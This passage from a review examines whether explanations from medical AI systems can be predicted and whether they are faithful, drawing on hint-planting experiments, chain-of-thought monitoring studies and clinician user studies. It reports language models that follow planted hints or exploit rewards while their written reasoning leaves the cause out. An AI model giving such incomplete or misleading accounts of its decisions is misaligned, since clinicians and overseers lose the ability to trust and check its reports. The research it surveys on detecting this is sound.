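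On several datasets where half of the system's decisions were wrong, observers reached baselines above 0.7 with only the task description and the names of the classes. They had seen no examples of the system's decisions.

For three of the four observers, explanations that described general concepts the system had learned helped most, but they typically added only one to three points. Lists of influential words helped less, and written justifications did not reliably help. The fourth observer, Llama 3.1 8B, made worse predictions with every kind of explanation.

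A bad explanation could do as well as a good one. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "scholarship", "Ph.D." and "professor", and marked them as evidence against the person being a dentist. Observers scored 0.712 with both.

The film reviews show most clearly that the observers were classifying the text themselves instead of predicting the system's decisions. When they were given only the names of the classes, their predictions matched the review's true class more than 90% of the time but matched the system's decisions only about half the time, which is what an observer who ignored the system would achieve. Poché and colleagues then told the observers that the goal was to reproduce another classifier's output, even if they disagreed with it, and this generally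 lowered the scores.

They call this a shortcut because the observer does the original task and largely ignores the evidence about the system, though they add that the explanations may still have had some influence. Three of the observers made the same prediction about 85% of the time, but they may all be taking the same shortcut, so agreement among several models is poor evidence that any of them is reading explanations as a person would.

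### Hiding the labels

An obvious remedy is to replace the class names with codes such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". An observer sorting biographies then no longer sees the labels "dentist" and "surgeon", and has to work out what the codes mean from the examples and explanations.

Poché and colleagues showed that hiding the class names creates a different shortcut. They invented an explanation that only names the class, so that a decision for "Class_0" comes with the concept "surgeon". This reveals nothing about how the system recognises surgeons. When the class names were visible, this explanation was no better than none. When they were hidden, it beat the best real method by 0.02 and no explanation by 0.14. Observers used it to translate the codes back into names and then sorted the biographies themselves. This is a form of answer leakage in which the explanation reveals the meaning of the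 labels.

Removing the class names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because "operates on patients" identifies a surgeon just as well. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend that any test with hidden labels include, as a baseline, an explanation that only names the class. If a method can't beat this baseline, the test has not shown that the method explains anything. They also recommend using several model observers, preferably more capable ones, reporting each one's results separately, and repeating the test enough times to get stable estimates. Papers should report the size of an improvement as well as its statistical significance, because a tiny gain can be significant in a large enough sample. Finally, they recommend including more of the system's mistakes and choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks, which makes the original shortcut less useful.

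The largest of these observers had about 15 billion parameters, and none reasoned before answering. A current frontier model might be much better at following the instruction to imitate another system. But it would also be better at the underlying task, so it could still solve the task itself instead of imitating the other system.

### Checking a model observer against clinicians

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which language models answered in place of people. In the largest comparison, covering 156 studies, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, and they tended to exaggerate effect sizes. The large gains of Hong and Roth's model observers fit this pattern.

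Hullman and colleagues object to checking a model against people in one setting and then assuming that the two are interchangeable in the next. They prefer to collect some human data in the study itself and use it to correct the model's results. Suppose a model observer reads *N* cases, and clinicians read a random *n* cases from the same source. Let $g$ be the model's gain on a case and $h$ the clinicians' gain, each 1, 0 or −1. A simple corrected estimate of the clinicians' average gain is

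$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - g_i)$$

If the model gains 0.30 on average, but clinicians gain 0.25 less than the model on the cases both have read, the estimated average gain for clinicians is 0.05.

This saves much human work only if the model gains from the same records as the clinicians do. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the model's gains and theirs. With the best weighting and unlimited model predictions, the number of human cases needed can fall by a share of ρ². The correlation in the 600 cases of Hase and colleagues was 0.29, which would save only 8% of the human cases. A correlation of 0.8 would save 64%.

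The clinicians should resemble the system's intended users and make predictions under the same conditions as the model. Both should choose an option for every case, with and without the record, and a fine-tuned model should not have seen more of the system's decisions than the clinicians have. Several clinicians should read each case, because their agreement with one another shows how much agreement to expect between them and a model. The study should also report results separately for the system's right and wrong decisions.

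Clinicians would also have to read records from every system in the comparison, because checking the model observer on ArgMed-Agents alone would not reveal whether clinicians rank the systems differently. The clinical decision support system that Hong and colleagues used stores its guidelines in the Resource Description Framework, a standard format that lets computers exchange facts, and its inference trace consists of nodes in that format. A fine-tuned model may use such a trace easily, but a doctor might prefer the ArgMed-Agents dialogue, which is in English, and the ranking of the two systems could reverse.

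The number of cases depends on how closely the model has to match people. In the data from Hase and colleagues, the difference between the model's gain and the person's gain has a variance of about 0.47. If a clinical study were similar, measuring the average difference to within 0.10 either way with 95% confidence would take about

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.47}{0.10^2} \approx 180$$

cases, and measuring it to within 0.05 would take about 720. The gap between ArgMed-Agents and the clinical system was only 0.04, so even the larger study could not tell whether the choice of observer was responsible for it.

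*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which people handle calibration and validation and models provide volume. It allows model estimates only after they pass a test of equivalence with human data. For studies that test whether one thing is as good as another, it excludes safety-critical claims that lack independent human validation. The claim that ArgMed-Agents comes close to the clinical system in explainability is one such claim, and no human reader has tried to predict the clinical system's decisions.

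## Can a record predict the decision and misdescribe how it was made?

Observers can correctly predict a decision from a record that misdescribes how the system reached it. ArgMed-Agents chose propranolol for the 18-year-old with migraine and tremor. Suppose her chart has an extra line, "Previous clinician suggests verapamil", and a language model that reads the chart chooses verapamil. The record of its reasoning might read, "Her headaches are pulsating, one-sided and worse with light, which points to migraine. Verapamil can prevent migraine, so I would start with that." When an experimenter deletes the extra line and reruns the model, it chooses propranolol.

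The symptoms were the same in both runs, so they can't explain why the model chose verapamil over propranolol. If repeated runs give the same results, the clinician's suggestion made the difference, but it isn't in the record. An observer who reads the record predicts verapamil and is scored correct. Checking the record's facts wouldn't expose the problem either, because the symptoms are real and some doctors use verapamil for migraine. The experimenter had to run the model twice to find the cause, and same-case prediction uses only one run.

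Subtracting the baseline can even reward the omission. An observer who knows medicine but hasn't seen the extra line would guess propranolol. After reading the record, the observer correctly predicts verapamil, so the score increases by the most possible for a single case.

### Planting a hint

Researchers look for this problem by planting a hint and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In an early example, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added misleading features to prompts, such as worked examples in which the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

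In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, they added six kinds of hint to general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

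Young ran a similar test on twelve models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. The measure is

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{influenced cases where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced cases}}$$

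The rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79% when the hint came from a stolen answer key, 54% when it was a professor's opinion, and 36% when the prompt claimed the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on the test and on how acknowledgement is judged. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, compared with 39% in the earlier one, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit. For the professor's opinion, the rate was 54% when one language model judged acknowledgement and 97% under a procedure that first searched for telltale words. A chain of thought can mention the professor without making clear that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. The exact rate is uncertain, but every one of these studies found cases where the reasoning left out an influence on the answer.

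Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard test questions with unmodified prompts. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

### Hints in medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with hints such as "The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time when it was wrong, but followed it about as often as the other two models.

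These results show how large the undeserved gain could be. ChatGPT followed the wrong hint 74% of the time, so at most 26% of its answers were correct. An observer who knew every correct answer but hadn't seen the hints would predict at most 26% of its decisions. If each explanation clearly argued for the option ChatGPT chose, the observer could predict every decision after reading the explanations. The gain would be at least 0.74, even though the explanations almost never mentioned the main cause of the decisions.

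A model may treat such a hint as an instruction from the user, which makes the test somewhat artificial. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) describes a more realistic source of misleading information, in which staff copy a diagnostic error from one note to the next until it looks like established history. The study tested two kinds of hint on 8,627 medical questions, a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option and a bare assertion that the same option was correct.

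The table shows how often three models chose the hinted option and how often the visible response, the part a user normally reads, did not mention the hint. The omission rates come from a subset of 1,153 questions and include responses that did not follow the hint.

| Model | Type of hint | Chose the hinted option | Hint missing from visible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | Fabricated evidence | 63% | 10% |
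| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | Bare assertion | 73% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Fabricated evidence | 43% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Bare assertion | 62% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | Fabricated evidence | 21% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | Bare assertion | 49% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the fabricated evidence did, and the responses mentioned it less often. Most responses that didn't mention the assertion had followed it: 88% for the DeepSeek model, 72% for gpt-oss-120b and 61% for GPT-5.4. Multiplying these figures by the last column shows that 53% to 67% of all responses to a bare assertion followed it without mentioning it. The effect also depended on the hint's source. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the hinted option by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 points for one attributed to the patient.

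### Deleting and altering the reasoning

Hint experiments test whether the record leaves out something that affected the answer. Researchers have also changed the reasons in the record to test whether those reasons affected the answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a 175-billion-parameter model's answers to eight kinds of question depended on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and made the model answer. They also inserted mistakes and let the model continue from there. One problem asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%, so its answer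 clearly depended on the text.

The reasoning changed the answer on more than 60% of algebra problems like this one, but on less than 10% of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over answering directly, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more text to process. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the wording didn't carry hidden information.

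Results on medical exam questions seem to resemble those on the school science questions. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. The researchers truncated the chains of thought, deleted steps, replaced decisive words and reordered sentences, then let the models continue. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy.

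Stable accuracy doesn't prove that the models ignored the text. Some answers may have become wrong while others became right. The models could also still see the question, so they may have noticed and repaired the damaged reasoning. But nine of the models also answered without any chain of thought, and the median difference in accuracy was only 0.4 points, in favour of answering directly. Most of these models were small, so the result may not hold for current frontier models.

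Xu and colleagues also edited the questions. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama 3.1 8B chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model chose acetazolamide again, and its new chain of thought was still about acute mountain sickness. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 73% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians found that it was still defensible after almost all the edits. More worryingly, the new detail appeared in the reasoning only about a tenth of the time. In the mountain sickness example, an observer could easily predict acetazolamide from the model's reasoning, even though that reasoning is about the wrong disease.

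### Do the cited findings matter?

Afolabi and colleagues required each reasoning step to quote the question, then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls this method the closest existing test of faithfulness for clinical reasoning.

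A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the reasons are false. If a patient has five symptoms and any two are enough to diagnose migraine, removing one never changes the diagnosis, even though all five support it. A careful doctor who listed all five as reasons would also fail this test.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that the removals corrected a larger share of wrong answers than they spoiled of right ones, and treat this as a sign of rationalisation. But the two groups differ greatly in size. ChatGPT originally got 92 of the 100 questions right, so its correction rate is based on only eight questions. Overall, the removals slightly lowered the accuracy of all three models, as one would expect if the passages were somewhat useful.

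Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 MedQA questions. The models named the clinical concepts behind each answer, and the researchers removed each concept from the question. Removing a concept changed the answer 23% of the time overall and 19% of the time for symptoms, the lowest rate for any type of concept. The overall rate was 21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues take this as evidence that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

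Unstable answers could produce the same pattern. An unsure model may change its answer after any edit, or even when it sees the same question again, and it is also wrong more often. The data fit this explanation, since the models' most consistent answers were also the least likely to change when a concept was removed. In the paper's worked example, about a newborn with a heart defect, removing "DiGeorge syndrome" counted as changing the answer, but the printed case never mentions that syndrome, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. Deleting an unrelated passage of similar length would show how often answers change when nothing relevant is removed.

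*Walk the Talk?* (2025) collected 50 responses to each of 30 MedQA questions and compared how much each concept influenced the answers with how much the explanations implied it did. GPT-3.5 had a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50, with a wide interval of 0.18 to 0.77, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. In one case, a model's explanations rarely mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, although it was among the strongest influences on the answer.

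All these tests compare outputs. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports the objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another but don't reveal how the model works inside. *A rubric landscape* found no clinical study that compared a model's internal representations with its written reasoning.

### Reasoning that matters and still misleads

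A chain of thought can drive a decision without revealing where the decision came from. Linzmayer and Elhadad showed this with 40 chains of thought in which the DeepSeek model followed a hint without mentioning it. They cut each chain off at various points, added the first part to the same question without the hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 30 times. Any remaining bias towards the hinted answer had to come from the partial chain of thought.

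With fabricated evidence, the model typically needed about a third of the original reasoning to choose the hinted answer at least half the time. With a bare assertion, it needed about 72%, though the later rise may partly reflect the normal tendency of reasoning to settle on an answer near the end. Deleting this reasoning would probably have changed many answers, so a deletion test would have found that it mattered, but a reader would still not have known about the hint.

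ArgMed-Agents has the same weakness. If the chart contained a hint that verapamil was the right choice, the language model might write a comparison that favoured verapamil without mentioning the hint, and the solver would then choose verapamil. Hong and colleagues did not test ArgMed-Agents with hints.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in a chain of thought influenced a later one. The researchers took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 about school maths problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They counted the removed sentence as an influence if the rewritten one had a clearly different meaning. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each time choosing which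 of four earlier sentences had influenced a marked one.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a technical background nor experience with AI helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time. They did better with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (38%) than with Qwen's (21%).

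In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model wrote about what to do first instead of stating the distance. The earlier sentence that restates the problem would be a natural choice because it gives this distance, but it was not the correct one.

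This example also shows the limits of the test. The model could do without the restatement because the distance was in the original problem. Removing the remark about breaking the problem down changed what the model wrote next, but not necessarily its final answer, so the participants were judging how the text developed rather than why the model gave its answer. They could probably have predicted the answer, 540 metres, easily, so someone can predict well without understanding much about how the text came about. Nobody seems to have run this test with clinicians and medical reasoning.

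### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) state their position in the title *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Levy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their experiment and recommend investigating reasoning texts instead of taking them at face value. The hint experiments are the best evidence for this view, because they show that a coherent record can leave out a known cause of the decision.

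Some reviews are more favourable to reasoning traces. *Critique of impure reason* equates insight into how a medical model reasons with explainable AI. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes clinical experts using the traces to check that a model has not missed an essential step, such as looking for reasons to avoid a treatment. It also acknowledges that the traces are sometimes unfaithful.

Such a check can be worthwhile even if the text had no effect on the decision. If the record for the migraine patient doesn't mention pregnancy, a doctor can ask about it before prescribing valproic acid. Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" when it does not drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what did drive the answer, and note that decorative reasoning may still help a reader audit the answer. But while such a record can help the doctor review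 the patient's case, the doctor can't learn from it why the model chose the drug.

Another defence is that users mainly need to predict what a system will do. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), as Young summarises them, argue that reasoning can be highly informative for monitoring even when it does not exactly mirror the computation. Linzmayer and Elhadad's results support this. They had a small language model look for decisions steered by something other than the clinical evidence. When it read gpt-oss-120b's full reasoning, it caught 46% of these decisions and wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones. With a description of the typical signs, it caught 78%, though that description came from the same data and may work less well elsewhere. Detection was always worse when the text didn't mention the hint.

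Predicting the decision on the same case gives this defence little support, because the user already has that decision. Users need to predict the next one, and the record is a good guide to it only while the hidden influence stays the same. Someone who read the invented record about verapamil would expect the same drug for the next patient with similar headaches, but the model may choose propranolol if that patient's chart contains no suggestion from a clinician.

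A third argument is that reasoning must be informative when a model can't do the task without it. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), who found that monitors perform well when a task forces misbehaviour into the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues' algebra problems fit this argument, since reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and the answers depended heavily on it. Their logic questions fit less well, because the answers also depended on the reasoning even though it barely improved accuracy.

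Medical exam questions probably don't meet the condition, because the models Xu and colleagues tested did about as well without reasoning. In Hong and colleagues' study, chain of thought raised GPT-4's accuracy by less than four points and lowered GPT-3.5's. The argument may hold for harder clinical problems. Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered more on difficult questions, but only 23 of their questions counted as hard, and unstable answers could again explain the difference. Even when a model needs its reasoning, the text can fail to show what influenced the answer, as happened in the 40 DeepSeek chains of thought.

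Researchers also disagree about whether omitting a hint makes a record unfaithful, since a record can be true but incomplete. The clinician's note might have prompted the model to consider verapamil, and the symptoms might then have influenced the choice. Human doctors don't always mention a colleague's remark that started them thinking either. But if removing the note changes the prescription, a doctor deciding whether to trust the recommendation needs to know that, even if the omission isn't unfaithful.

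### Training records to be predictable

Developers can make records clearer for readers by rewarding predictability. InstructGPT's reasoning about the woman who wanted to stop smoking ended with a referral that wasn't among the options. A reward for correct predictions would favour a version that explained how that referral led to motivational interviewing.

Training that rewards correct prediction would favour a record that only names the chosen option as much as one that explains the choice. For the migraine patient, a record that mentions the clinician's suggestion and one that mentions only the symptoms both let the observer predict verapamil, so they earn the same reward. If the observer finds the suggestion distracting, training will tend to remove it from the record.

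The score can also rise without any training. Suppose a model writes *k* independent drafts of its reasoning for the same decision, and an observer can predict the decision from each with probability *q*. The chance that at least one draft works is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

With *q* = 0.7 and four drafts, a developer who kept only a draft that worked could raise the predictability score from 0.70 to 0.99 without changing how the model makes decisions.

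Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers made models' reasoning modestly more faithful, but faithfulness then levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Some developers reward the quality of the reasoning directly. *Mind the Rarities* (2026) trains a model to diagnose rare skin diseases by teaching it to prefer the better of two reasoning records of similar length. The worse record either reaches a wrong diagnosis or reaches the same diagnosis as the better one but contains three or four deliberate errors of logic. A predictability score couldn't separate a flawed record from a sound one with the same diagnosis. This training should produce sounder arguments, but a sound argument can still leave out what caused the decision. To reward disclosure, a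 developer has to know what influenced the decision, as Hase and Potts did when they planted hints and rewarded reasoning that revealed the hints' effect.

### Which text does the user see?

Current reasoning models usually produce a long reasoning trace and then a shorter visible response, and the two can disclose different things. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted wrong answer. The words appeared only in the trace in 55% of cases, in both texts in 32%, in neither in 12%, and only in the response in 0.5%. For gpt-oss-120b, 93% of the traces contained such words, but none of the 819 responses did. Word searches are crude, since "source" or "pattern" can appear for other reasons, but Linzmayer and Elhadad found the same imbalance with a more careful method. Hints were missing from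 at most 19% of the traces they could read.

Linzmayer and Elhadad note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full reasoning traces of their leading models, and users may get a summary instead. The summary is also generated text, and it can omit a hint that the trace mentioned. It may also be easier to predict from, because it is short and leads straight to the conclusion. The predictability score could then rise even though the account of the decision is less complete.

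In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the observer could read all the reasoning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, because neither model had a separate hidden trace. Anyone repeating the experiment with a current model would have to choose whether the observer reads the trace, the summary or the visible response, and should report that choice. Access also limits how well anyone can check for outside influence. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's test, the monitor caught at most 32% of the steered decisions from visible responses, compared with 78% from the best full traces. A hospital that receives only the responses can't assume that results from full traces apply to what its doctors will read.

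## Does predictability help clinicians use the system well?

A doctor who uses a decision support system has to judge whether its advice is right and then decide what to do for the patient. A doctor can predict the advice perfectly and still fail at both of these tasks.

Suppose the 18-year-old with migraine and tremor also has asthma, and the system's record reads, "Her one-sided, pulsating headaches point to migraine. Propranolol prevents migraine and also reduces tremor, so a single drug would treat both." A reader can predict that the system will recommend propranolol, and every statement in the record is true. But propranolol can trigger asthma attacks, and the record doesn't mention her asthma, so a doctor who only follows its argument will accept dangerous advice.

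A doctor who rejects propranolol still has to choose another treatment for the patient. Verapamil wouldn't help with her tremor, and valproic acid could harm a fetus. The doctor has to ask how much the tremor bothers her and whether she might become pregnant, and being able to predict the system's advice doesn't answer those questions.

### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The researchers asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The interviewees wanted to know which findings led to such a prediction, so they could compare it with their own judgment. They also wanted to know how certain the prediction was and what the system had not taken into account,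 such as part of the patient's history. They could accept a model that made mistakes if it was clear why it performed badly.

The clinicians saw explanations largely as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. A trace that contains rules without reasons, like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, is of little use for this, even if it makes the system's decision easy to predict.

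One of their wishes does come close to predictability. All ten wanted to develop "a sense of when it's working and when it's limited", and they expected to get it by using the system on their own patients. Such a sense is closer to new-case prediction than to same-case prediction.

Ten clinicians who already knew about machine learning are a small and unusual sample, and people don't always know what will help them. The clinicians' answers also depended on the setting. They thought seeing similar past patients could help with a diagnosis, but not in an emergency.

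### What researchers measure

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* that most papers on medical explanations focus on understanding, trust and performance. A prediction test could count as a measure of understanding, but such tests seem to be rare in medicine, though Hong and colleagues ran one with 50 students.

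User studies of any kind are hard to find. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched five databases and had 274 papers about healthcare after two rounds of screening, but kept only 82 after closer reading. The excluded papers included 84 with no user evaluation and another 39 that did not evaluate the explanation.

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of clinical decision support systems, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and confidence, but they often took more mental effort to use and didn't match how doctors reason. More trust is an improvement only if the advice deserves it, so these results don't show that the explanations led to better care.

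Gambetti and colleagues consider tests without human participants useful for early prototypes but insufficient for a system that is ready for use. Hong and colleagues' later experiment used a language model as the observer, so it was a test without human participants.

### Plausible arguments that doctors wouldn't repeat

In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians about ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, fainting, or a seizure with a psychological cause. The system was a *Bayesian network*, a model that links risk factors, diseases and symptoms by probabilities.

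The researchers used fixed templates to turn the system's diagnoses into short arguments. One template named two features that supported the diagnosis. Another described what would have to be different for the system to choose each of the other two diagnoses. A third gave reasons for ruling those two out.

All three templates reveal the answer, because a reader who can rule out two of three diagnoses knows which one is left, so an observer would score close to 1 with any of them. The physicians still clearly preferred the arguments that named supporting features, which they found the most comprehensible and plausible, but they considered none of the three kinds very complete.

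Most of the clinicians said they would not use arguments like the system's to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they knew nothing about how reliable the predictions and explanations were. It also bothered them that the system used the same kinds of argument for every patient, whether the case was simple or ambiguous. When they explained the diagnoses themselves, they most often said that the case was typical of the disease, which none of the system's templates could express.

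The study doesn't show whether the arguments would improve diagnosis. The physicians made their own diagnoses before seeing the arguments, and in eight of the ten cases they all chose the right diagnosis.

Liedeker and colleagues also mention an experiment by Grando and colleagues, who used argument templates and critical questions, much as ArgMed-Agents does, to explain unexpected responses to treatment. The clinicians sometimes preferred less explanation and sometimes preferred text to diagrams. Doctors might likewise want less than the full ArgMed-Agents graph, even if the graph makes the decision easier to predict.

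### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with a chain of thought.

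Every format showed the model's preferred diagnosis, so the radiologists would have had no trouble predicting it, but the format still affected how well they did. In the table, advice counts as followed if the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's preferred one. The last two columns cover cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were both right or both wrong.

| Format | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control (points) | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
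|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Only the gain with chain of thought was statistically significant (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). The advantage of chain of thought over the diagnosis alone was 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the model's mistakes. The table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time whether they had seen a chain of thought or almost no explanation. (Some would have made the same mistake without any advice, so not all of this is over-reliance.)

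The model's advice was also more accurate with a chain of thought, correct for 16 of the 20 patients instead of 15. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so one extra correct answer in 20 could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues also ran a comparison using only cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with a chain of thought, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and chain of thought had no significant advantage. However, this comparison leaves out many of the cases where the advice could have made a difference. Another analysis kept all the cases, adjusted for whether the advice was correct, and still favoured chain of thought. The reasoning may well have helped, but probably by less than 7.2 points.

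The result for the ranked list is surprising because doctors routinely compare several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. The cases with wrong advice also differed between formats, and some wrong answers may have been more tempting than others.

Explanations also helped specialists, though less. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* compared an AI system that explained its diagnoses with one that did not. The explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 points. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to patients with and without the disease. Eye tracking suggested that disagreeing with the AI took the dermatologists more mental effort.

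### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

When an AI system's advice is wrong, an explanation may leave readers who can't check it worse off. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph with and without help from an AI system that classified ten correctly and two incorrectly.

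Some participants saw only the system's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much each kind of help changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Type of help | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
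| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. In one case, the system mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma. A language model wrote an explanation to fit that prediction, which included the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma. A reader could easily predict the system's answer from that statement and would also be more likely to believe the answer.

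The overall benefit depends on how often the system is right. If *a* is its accuracy and the two effects of written explanations stay the same, lay people's accuracy changes by

$$13.4\,a - 21.1\,(1-a)$$

percentage points. For ten right answers out of 12, this gives the 7.7 in the table. It reaches zero when the system is right about 61% of the time. Below about 58%, people would do better with the bare prediction than with the explanation. How easily they could predict the system's answers would not reveal which side of these thresholds they were on.

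Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the explanations often made lay people more confident in wrong answers. In their own account, Xu and colleagues measure how closely confidence followed accuracy. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened this link for lay people. For physicians, the explanations strengthened it, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI, and the benefit remained even when the AI was wrong. Hong and Roth's students, who were not predicting medical decisions, also became much more confident with hardly any gain in accuracy.

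The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its lead author, Orson Xu, later said in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but that for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

### How well does expertise protect doctors?

The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Their task was much harder than the lay people's because they had to name the disease in a photograph without a list of options. When they worked without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who switches from a wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis is following bad advice, but the switch doesn't change the accuracy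 figure.

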